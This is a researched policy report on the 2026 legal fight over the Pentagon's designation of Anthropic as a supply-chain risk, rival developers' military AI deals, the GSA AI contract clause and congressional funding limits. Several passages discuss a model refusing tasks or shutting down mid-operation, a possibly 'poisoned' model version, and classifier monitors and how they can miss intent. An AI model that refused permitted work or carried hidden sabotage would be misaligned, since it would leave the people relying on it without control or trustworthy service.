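Congress passed the first supply-chain law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must first determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. The law does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies, or forbid contractors to deal with it in their other business.

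The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to the heads of all federal agencies, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes this provision as rarely used. The provision defines supply chain risk more broadly than the 2010 law does, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond, but the agency can act first when there is an urgent national security need. Hegseth invoked both laws on March 3.

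The Defense Production Act of 1950, by contrast, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Governments have mostly used it for physical goods, and it is unclear whether it could force a company to sell software on terms it offers to nobody, or to retrain a model so that it refuses less. Commerce Department rules under the Act let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so no court considered the question.

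Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, only days before Hegseth called the company a danger to it. The two positions could both be held, since a military that relies on a supplier it distrusts might want to compel that supplier for a while and then replace it. But officials who really expected sabotage would have had little reason to force the company to keep supplying them.

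### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped the government from carrying out the president's ban, Hegseth's ban on dealing with the company and the designation under the 2010 law. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency pause of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case.

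In the final judgment, on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The main evidence was what officials had written. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in the memo that the risk increased when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation against critics.

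The government replied that the dispute was about contract terms, and that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. It added that officials would hardly have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish the company's speech. Lin was unconvinced, because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for classified work. The Pentagon had raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

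Lin is less persuasive in reading a government filing as an admission that Anthropic could not have escaped by accepting the Pentagon's terms. On that reading, the department would still have feared secret changes to the model. But on February 24, Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic escape by accepting those terms. If Anthropic had signed, it very probably would have kept its contract, whatever Amodei had said in interviews.

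Lin's findings about the 2010 law depend less on anyone's motives. She held that the statute concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Neither the record nor Hegseth's notices to Congress contained any discussion of less intrusive measures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

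The technical case for the designation also narrowed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version first. The government produced nothing to rebut this. By the summer it argued only that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". Lin accepted that this was possible but observed that it was equally possible with many other technology suppliers.

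She also ruled that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and heard the company's response before acting. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. In that case, the court held that even Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company", should have had advance notice and a chance to respond.

The government did not defend Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorized the order, though Hegseth had never withdrawn it. Lin did reject Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. But she refused to suspend her own order for even seven days.

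### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The challenge to the designation under the 2018 Act went directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as the Act requires. On April 8 a three-judge panel declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. The decision did not undo Lin's injunction, which covered the other designation, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that it did. Lin confirmed in August that the injunction had remained in force for more than five months.

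Outside briefs overwhelmingly supported Anthropic. They came from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only the America First Policy Institute filed an outside brief for the government. The support for Anthropic shows more about how alarmed other companies and their staff were than about the law, and it did not persuade the court.

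On September 25 the D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Claude "after Anthropic refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act. They found that weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job and that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

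The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This argument is better than the one the government had abandoned in California. A model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even if the developer can no longer access it, as the disease agency's experience shows. But the two limits in dispute were contract clauses, so removing them would not have made Claude any less likely to refuse a task or shut down unexpectedly.

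Katsas and Rao also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), their view was that the designation came from the company's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have ruled for Anthropic. According to the Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority about whether the company met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, so she presumably thought it did not. The split was not simply partisan. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson, and in April she had sat on the panel that refused to suspend the designation.

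Critics of the decision have focused on the same definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves other contractors unsure where they stand.

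On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's judgment.

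The request for a full-court rehearing was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Full-court rehearings are rare, though, and three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

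### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| **Who must pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Other measures under review** | The president's ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
| **Did the government retaliate for speech?** | Yes | No |
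| **Result** | Lin struck down the designation and blocked both bans. | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain. |

The courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. One law concerns sabotage by "an adversary" and is hard to apply to a company that openly insists on its terms. The other covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, so it fits such a company more easily, although Henderson evidently thought that it did not reach Anthropic either.

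Lin was also reviewing much broader measures than the D.C. Circuit was. Banning Claude at the housing finance regulator does nothing to protect military operations, and neither does ordering a defense contractor to stop using Claude in its commercial business. These measures look like punishment because they have so little to do with the stated danger. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the government could more plausibly say it would have imposed whatever Amodei had said in public.

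The two courts do disagree on free speech, however. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations and public quarrel. Lin concluded that he was punishing speech, while the panel concluded that he was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Both rulings can remain in force because Lin's court is bound by the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit. The government was expected to appeal her judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin and the D.C. Circuit stood by its panel, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to resolve the conflict.

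### What Anthropic lost and what it kept

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, at least for now, and can no longer work as a subcontractor on Pentagon projects. It also began losing other business before Lin's injunction. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how their association with it might affect them.

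The total loss is much less certain. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast while seeking an injunction, which then prevented much of the predicted loss. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since, but a company that is growing quickly can lose a great deal of business and still grow.

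Anthropic kept its right to sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The government was also still somewhat interested in the company. Anthropic began offering its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity in April, and on April 17 Amodei held talks with senior White House officials that the company described as productive. News outlets reported around the same time that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, although the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in its systems.

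Anthropic also kept both of its red lines. No developer in the record so far has kept a limit at greater loss to itself or against a more powerful opponent, so this is the clearest success on the first test, whether a developer keeps a limit when doing so hurts it. It is less clear that the refusal changed what the military could do, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order.

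### What the next firm can expect

A company considering refusal can now expect courts to stop the government's most extreme reactions. Lin's first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government gave up defending its order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. But no court has restored Anthropic's military business, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the Pentagon may treat a supplier's insistence on its own terms as a security risk. Being excluded as a risk is worse for a supplier than losing a contract, because it also keeps the supplier's product out of other companies' work for the Pentagon.

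Customers may cut ties even where the law does not require it. In March the Justice Department told Lin that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Yet Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon has little reason to test the ban's limits when it can buy a different model.

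The rulings also give companies a legal reason to refuse in public, despite the risks. Amodei's statements angered officials and may have made a quiet settlement harder. But they are also why Anthropic won its First Amendment claim, since Lin protected the company's speech and not its right to a contract on its own terms. Refusing in private would have weakened a firm's case in California without helping it in Washington.

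The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, and the exclusion remained in effect throughout. Anthropic could afford to wait because the Pentagon supplied only a small part of its income. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military could go out of business before a court ruled in its favor.

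## What did rival developers accept, and can contract terms hold?

By the end of April 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Google had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI says it still kept Anthropic's two red lines. Critics say most of the company's limits only repeat existing law, which the Pentagon interprets for itself.

### OpenAI's deal and its revision

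OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and published parts of it the next day. It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had fought over only the first two. OpenAI claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation.

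The two sides had negotiated for only a few days. Tillipman recounts that Altman later called the deal "rushed" and admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2, after a public backlash, Altman announced new terms.

| | Published February 28 | Added March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **General standard** | "All lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | No change |
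| **Surveillance of Americans** | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| **Purchased personal data** | Not mentioned | The ban covers deliberate tracking that uses commercially acquired data. |
| **NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies** | Not mentioned | They would need a new agreement. |
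| **Autonomous weapons** | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". | No change |
| **Other high-stakes decisions** | The model may not take decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. | No change |

The new surveillance term may be broader than the one Anthropic wanted, because it isn't limited to mass surveillance. But two qualifications worry Tillipman. The term begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which could either reinforce the ban or limit it to what the law already forbids. It also covers only intentional surveillance, and the published text doesn't define surveillance. If an analyst uses a model to study a foreign network and the model produces profiles of the Americans who write to that network, the Pentagon could say it never set out to monitor them.

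Tillipman thinks the two companies' approaches differ mainly in who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted exceptions that would have ruled out certain uses even if the government considered them legal. OpenAI mostly accepted limits defined by existing law and Pentagon policy.

Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI generally couldn't sue the government for violating other people's constitutional rights, as Washington Technology explains, but it could claim that the government had broken its agreement with OpenAI.

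### xAI and Google

xAI made its deal before Google did, and Fortune (2026) reports that it too allowed "any lawful purpose". Google followed on April 27, when it amended an existing contract to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security.

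Most public information about Google's terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on a person familiar with the deal. By that account, Google conceded more than OpenAI had. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that Google also has no veto over how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

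Anthropic refused, OpenAI accepted with conditions, and two months later Google accepted with fewer, which is roughly what one would expect if competition weakens limits. Three partly secret deals can't establish a trend, though, and Google turned down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It had dropped its public pledge against weapons a year earlier, so no published ban required it to withdraw. Google was apparently unwilling to help build a particular weapon but willing to supply a general model without controlling its use.

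### How far did rivals replace Claude?

OpenAI signed within hours, but the Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System included the model and was reportedly using it to propose targets in the war with Iran. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

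In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil only on August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon had been discussing this platform when their dispute began. In mid-September the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

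On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean summary of that report, gives the original target as the end of August and attributes a delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than one month, which fits better with the 180 days that the Pentagon's chief information officer had allowed in March. It isn't clear whether the NSA also stopped. The NSA had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, and OpenAI's deal excluded the agency.

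The Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude shows that the model was hard to remove, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's refusal constrained the military. The Pentagon kept using Claude until other models were ready. It also says it never intended either of the uses Anthropic prohibited, and outsiders can't tell whether the refusal prevented any such use.

The next refusal by a developer may have less effect. When Google signed, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier. With several models already approved and installed, it could switch in much less than seven months.

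Still, the refusal affected Anthropic's rivals. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after OpenAI announced its deal. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's amendment to this backlash. If that is right, Anthropic's refusal indirectly helped add a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data to OpenAI's contract.

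That influence didn't last long. More than 560 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive to refuse a classified deal. News of the agreement came within hours of the letter's publication, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. By then Google could also see that OpenAI had survived the boycott and kept its contract.

### What "lawful" leaves open

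Surveillance law often regulates how the government obtains information more strictly than how it uses that information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. The ruling didn't address whether agencies may buy location records without a warrant, a practice that worried Anthropic.

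OpenAI's first terms might have allowed the Pentagon to track Americans with purchased records, because they barred only monitoring that existing law already prohibited. The amended terms forbid deliberate tracking of this kind. Google's deal reportedly has no comparable restriction, so the Pentagon may be able to use Gemini for tracking that it has promised not to do with ChatGPT.

The terms on weapons have a similar gap. OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where a rule requires human control. The main Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commanders can exercise by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon rather than by approving each strike. If no other rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the contract doesn't bar OpenAI's models from directing it independently.

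A flexible standard makes military sense. A ship's defenses may have to shoot down a missile faster than a sailor can approve the shot, and the right amount of human judgment for that system would be far too little for one that targets people in a city. But a company that wants a person to approve every lethal decision can't secure that with a contract that only requires the Pentagon to follow its own policy.

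The defense secretary can also rewrite the policy. OpenAI says later changes can't loosen its limits because its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Washington Technology finds only limited support for this in the published text. The contract cites the January 25, 2023, version of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later policy changes apply.

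OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, and it also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its connection, but less of an obstacle for a weapon that can stay connected or a system that picks targets on a server and sends them to the weapon.

### Could a developer detect a breach?

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, but OpenAI has arranged to see more of how the military uses its models. The models run behind what OpenAI calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that screen the use of a model for forbidden activity), and some of the company's security-cleared engineers work with the military. If the system works as OpenAI describes, it could block a forbidden request when someone makes it, which no contract clause can do. Tillipman thinks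 this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal.

But the requests a classifier checks may not include the reason for them. An analyst who asks a model to match phone locations with home addresses could be looking for foreign agents or for American protesters. OpenAI's cleared staff might ask which, but they would depend on the military for the answer. If they found a breach, secrecy rules would probably stop them from describing it in public, so OpenAI could end the contract without being able to explain why.

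The published text also doesn't settle whether OpenAI may block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack. Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would prevail, because in it he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

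At a staff meeting, Altman said he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the safeguard lasts only while OpenAI's models are better than those of rivals with fewer restrictions. This is a pressing concern because Google has reportedly promised to adjust its settings on request.

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic because it didn't want a private company constraining military operations. But Washington Technology points out that OpenAI runs its model on its own cloud and can change the filters, so it seems to have more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Tillipman suggests elsewhere that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling its model mid-operation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of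 its controls. Either the Pentagon cares less about that risk than it told the courts, or OpenAI has less discretion than it says.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. Rules on surveillance and lethal force normally come from legislatures or public rulemaking, where people can object before the rules take effect and courts can interpret them afterwards. OpenAI and the Pentagon wrote their terms in private over a few days and rewrote them over a weekend. The public learned of the changes from Altman's posts on X.

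The strength of a developer's terms also depends on how the government buys the model. For ordinary commercial purchases, Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation limits the government's ability to demand more than is customary in the market, and a developer can often charge extra for wider rights. Agencies have much more room to insist on their own terms under Part 15, which covers negotiated purchases. An "other transaction" starts with no default terms. OpenAI hasn't said which route its 2026 deal took, so outsiders can't tell what the company could do about a breach.

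Some models reach the military inside another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir. The developer's limits on use may then be in its commercial agreement with that company, with different remedies from those in the developer's own contract with the government. Even firm terms negotiated with the Pentagon might therefore not fully cover how soldiers use the model.

Tillipman adds that the government also loses from this arrangement. It needs audit rights, protection for its data and the ability to change suppliers, but it often fails to get them when it buys quickly on commercial terms. Punishing a company for hard bargaining makes this worse, because other suppliers will hesitate to object even when the government's terms are bad for both sides.

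There is also a good case for governing AI through contract terms. Congress may take years to pass a law, while a purchasing requirement can apply to the next contract. A buyer can also insist on testing, records of use and human controls while engineers are still designing a system, when these are much easier to add. The Lieber Institute makes this argument for governing military AI through procurement. A company that builds these features for its largest customer may well keep them for everyone else.

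Tillipman would probably agree about the value of design, since she trusts OpenAI's technical controls more than its contract language. The disagreement is about whether officials can be relied on to ask for the right things. In January the Pentagon used its purchasing power to ask for models with fewer constraints. Procurement can shape how companies design AI, but whether it makes AI safer depends on who controls the purchasing.

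### The GSA clause

GSA's draft clause of March 2026, GSAR 552.239-7001, included a license "for any lawful Government purpose", which would have extended the Pentagon's standard to civilian agencies. The draft text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

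The draft left developers two ways to keep some limits. First, it didn't require them to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model could apparently have survived, but refusals that depended on a written policy could not. Developers that wanted to keep a limit would therefore have had a reason to train it into the model. Second, an agency and a supplier could agree to change the license for a particular order, though only a supplier with real bargaining power could expect an agency to agree.

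The draft required "eyes off" handling of government data, which meant that a supplier's staff could look at it only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This is a sensible protection for tax or health records, but it would also have made it difficult for a company to find out whether an agency was breaching its usage policy.

Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a narrower version on June 17. The new license was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in each contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Under those terms, a company supplying a tool for summarizing public comments would no longer be licensing it for every other lawful use. Venable, a law firm, warned that developers still needed to watch how broadly each contract described the work.

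GSA issued a final clause in late September, after more than 75 further comments. It adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use the clause at once and may add it to existing contracts. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the clause took effect on October 19, and the formal rulemaking was still to come in late November.

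The final clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the final clause "a better balance" but thought it left some room for officials to pressure a supplier for political reasons, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

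Suppliers got GSA to narrow its license by objecting together in a public consultation, and none of them had to risk a contract alone as Anthropic did. The same approach may not work for military contracts. GSA was writing general terms that it needed many companies to accept, while the Pentagon was negotiating in private with a few developers, some of them eager to replace a rival. Many suppliers also wanted to protect their intellectual property and limit their liability, so they would have objected regardless of their views on surveillance or weapons.

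The clause also gives some support to the view that procurement can improve how companies design and manage AI. The final version requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. Zava notes that the clause also gives agencies access to a replacement model and lets them run their own tests, and recommends that private buyers ask for the same.

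## How do conditions on funding work, and have they restrained agencies before?

Officials who write a purchasing clause can later rewrite it, but they can't lawfully spend money that Congress has withheld. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Congress has used this power to end a bombing campaign and close a surveillance program, though the bombing ban worked much better.

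### Authorizing, appropriating and forbidding

Congress usually passes two kinds of law for a federal program. An authorization, such as the NDAA, creates the program and sets its rules. An appropriation then lets the agency commit and pay money for a stated purpose. Saturno (2023) explains in *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* that Congress need not fund everything it has authorized. It can therefore leave a program in place but ban or cap spending on one part of it.

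House and Senate rules try to keep policy out of appropriations bills, which affects how members word a funding limitation. In a debate on the 1910 fortifications budget, the chair rejected an amendment requiring that all materials be American-made, then accepted the same rule reworded as a ban on spending the money on materials made elsewhere. House members can object to a clause that gives officials new duties or makes money depend on a future event. Members can waive these rules, and a clause that becomes law is binding even if it broke them. But complicated conditions fit more easily into the NDAA.

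The choice of bill also affects what happens to officials who break the ban. The Antideficiency Act sets penalties for officials who spend more money than they have or spend money in ways Congress has forbidden. The Justice Department and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, disagree about when the Act applies, according to *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020). GAO applies it to a ban in any law, while the Justice Department applies it only if the ban is in the law that provided the money. On the department's reading, an official who ignored an AI spending ban in the NDAA would break the NDAA but not the Antideficiency Act. Congress could avoid this dispute by putting the ban in the defense appropriations act.

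Funding conditions also differ in how much they leave to the agency.

| Condition | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat ban** | The agency may not spend money on the activity. | A 1973 law ended funding for US combat in Indochina. |
| **Ban until certification** | The money stays locked until an official vouches for something, such as a test result. | Congress could withhold money for an AI targeting system until the defense secretary certifies its error rate. |
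| **Ban with a waiver** | An official can lift the ban, usually by citing national security. | A 1995 law withheld State Department building funds until the US embassy in Israel moved to Jerusalem, unless the president waived the penalty. |
| **Reporting duty** | The agency may spend the money but must tell Congress what it is doing. | The Pentagon must report every year through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. |

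Certifications can be unreliable because the official who signs them often wants the program to go ahead. A waiver can make a ban almost meaningless. Presidents of both parties waived the embassy penalty every six months for almost two decades before the embassy opened in Jerusalem in 2018. A reporting duty doesn't stop an activity by itself, but it gives Congress information it needs to write a sensible ban.

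### A sample clause

Suppose Congress wanted to stop agencies from using AI to follow Americans through purchased data, one of the practices that worried Anthropic. It might write:

> None of the funds made available by this or any other Act may be obligated or expended during fiscal year 2027 to use an artificial intelligence system to track United States persons by means of commercially acquired data, unless a court has issued a warrant for the person tracked.

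The word "funds" covers the analyst's salary and the cost of the servers as well as the price of the model, so an agency couldn't escape the ban by getting the software free. But the clause limits spending, so it doesn't make the tracking itself a crime and wouldn't clearly cover work that someone else paid for. "This or any other Act" extends the ban to money from other laws, which an agency might otherwise use to pay for the same work.

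A funding condition that bans only the "use" of a system leaves the agency free to buy, build and test it, and to have it ready when the ban ends. Adding "develop" would close that gap, but it could also stop research into how such systems fail.

Most disputes would probably be about what counts as the banned activity. A model that maps a foreign spy's contacts may produce a record of an American's movements, and the agency could say it was tracking the spy. Congress could ban spending that has "the effect" of tracking Americans, which would cover this case but might also block legitimate intelligence work. An agency could also switch to data it had not bought, or argue that its software was an ordinary database and not AI.

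The exception for warrants is narrow because a judge has to approve each one. If the clause instead exempted "foreign intelligence purposes", the agency would decide for itself how much the exception covered. The ban would expire on September 30, 2027, when the fiscal year ends, unless Congress renewed it.

### The case for restricting the buyer

A ban on Pentagon spending for a particular use of AI applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and also covers software the Pentagon writes for itself. No developer therefore loses the work to a less scrupulous rival.

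Conditions on funding also address the Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic, that a private company shouldn't decide how an elected government fights. Members of Congress are elected too, and the Constitution gives them control of spending. Officials may still think a particular ban is unwise, but they can't object that a private company imposed it.

Funding limitations also have a better chance of becoming law than most proposals. Congress has to fund the military every year, and it has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. A president who dislikes one clause must sign or veto the whole bill, because the Supreme Court struck down the line-item veto in 1998. The need to pass the whole bill can also work against restraint, because party leaders can drop a clause during private negotiations over the final text, and few members will vote against the entire defense budget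 to save it.

A federal funding ban also doesn't cover everyone who might misuse a model. A city police force or a foreign government could still buy the tracking system with its own money.

### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a Pentagon research program to develop software that could find terrorists by searching enormous collections of records, such as travel bookings, card payments and medical records, for signs of a planned attack. In January 2002, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up an office to run the program under John Poindexter, a retired admiral.

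Congress first had to work out what the Total Information Awareness (TIA) program included. A senior Pentagon official said it would cost $10 million in fiscal 2003, but that covered only joining its parts together. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* lists a total of $137.5 million for all 16 of the office's research efforts. A ban on the "TIA system" alone might therefore have left more than nine-tenths of the money unrestricted.

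Supporters hoped the software would connect clues scattered across many agencies, while critics worried about privacy and false alarms. The Congressional Research Service imagined a system searching a million records that included 5,000 terrorists. If it caught 30 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 30 percent of everyone else, investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists. DARPA replied that it would use several methods in sequence to narrow the list.

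Congress first limited TIA in February 2003, through an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden. Funding would stop unless the administration reported on the program by May 20, or the president certified that a report was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. Research could then continue, but the Pentagon needed specific approval in law before it deployed any part of TIA or gave it to another agency. The amendment exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence about people who were not Americans.

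In *Intelligence Authorization*, Wyden (2003) told the Senate he would object to considering any bill that might weaken these limits. The Pentagon had said it would search only lawfully collected information, but this did not reassure him because the government could lawfully obtain almost anything about anyone. Anthropic made much the same argument in 2026.

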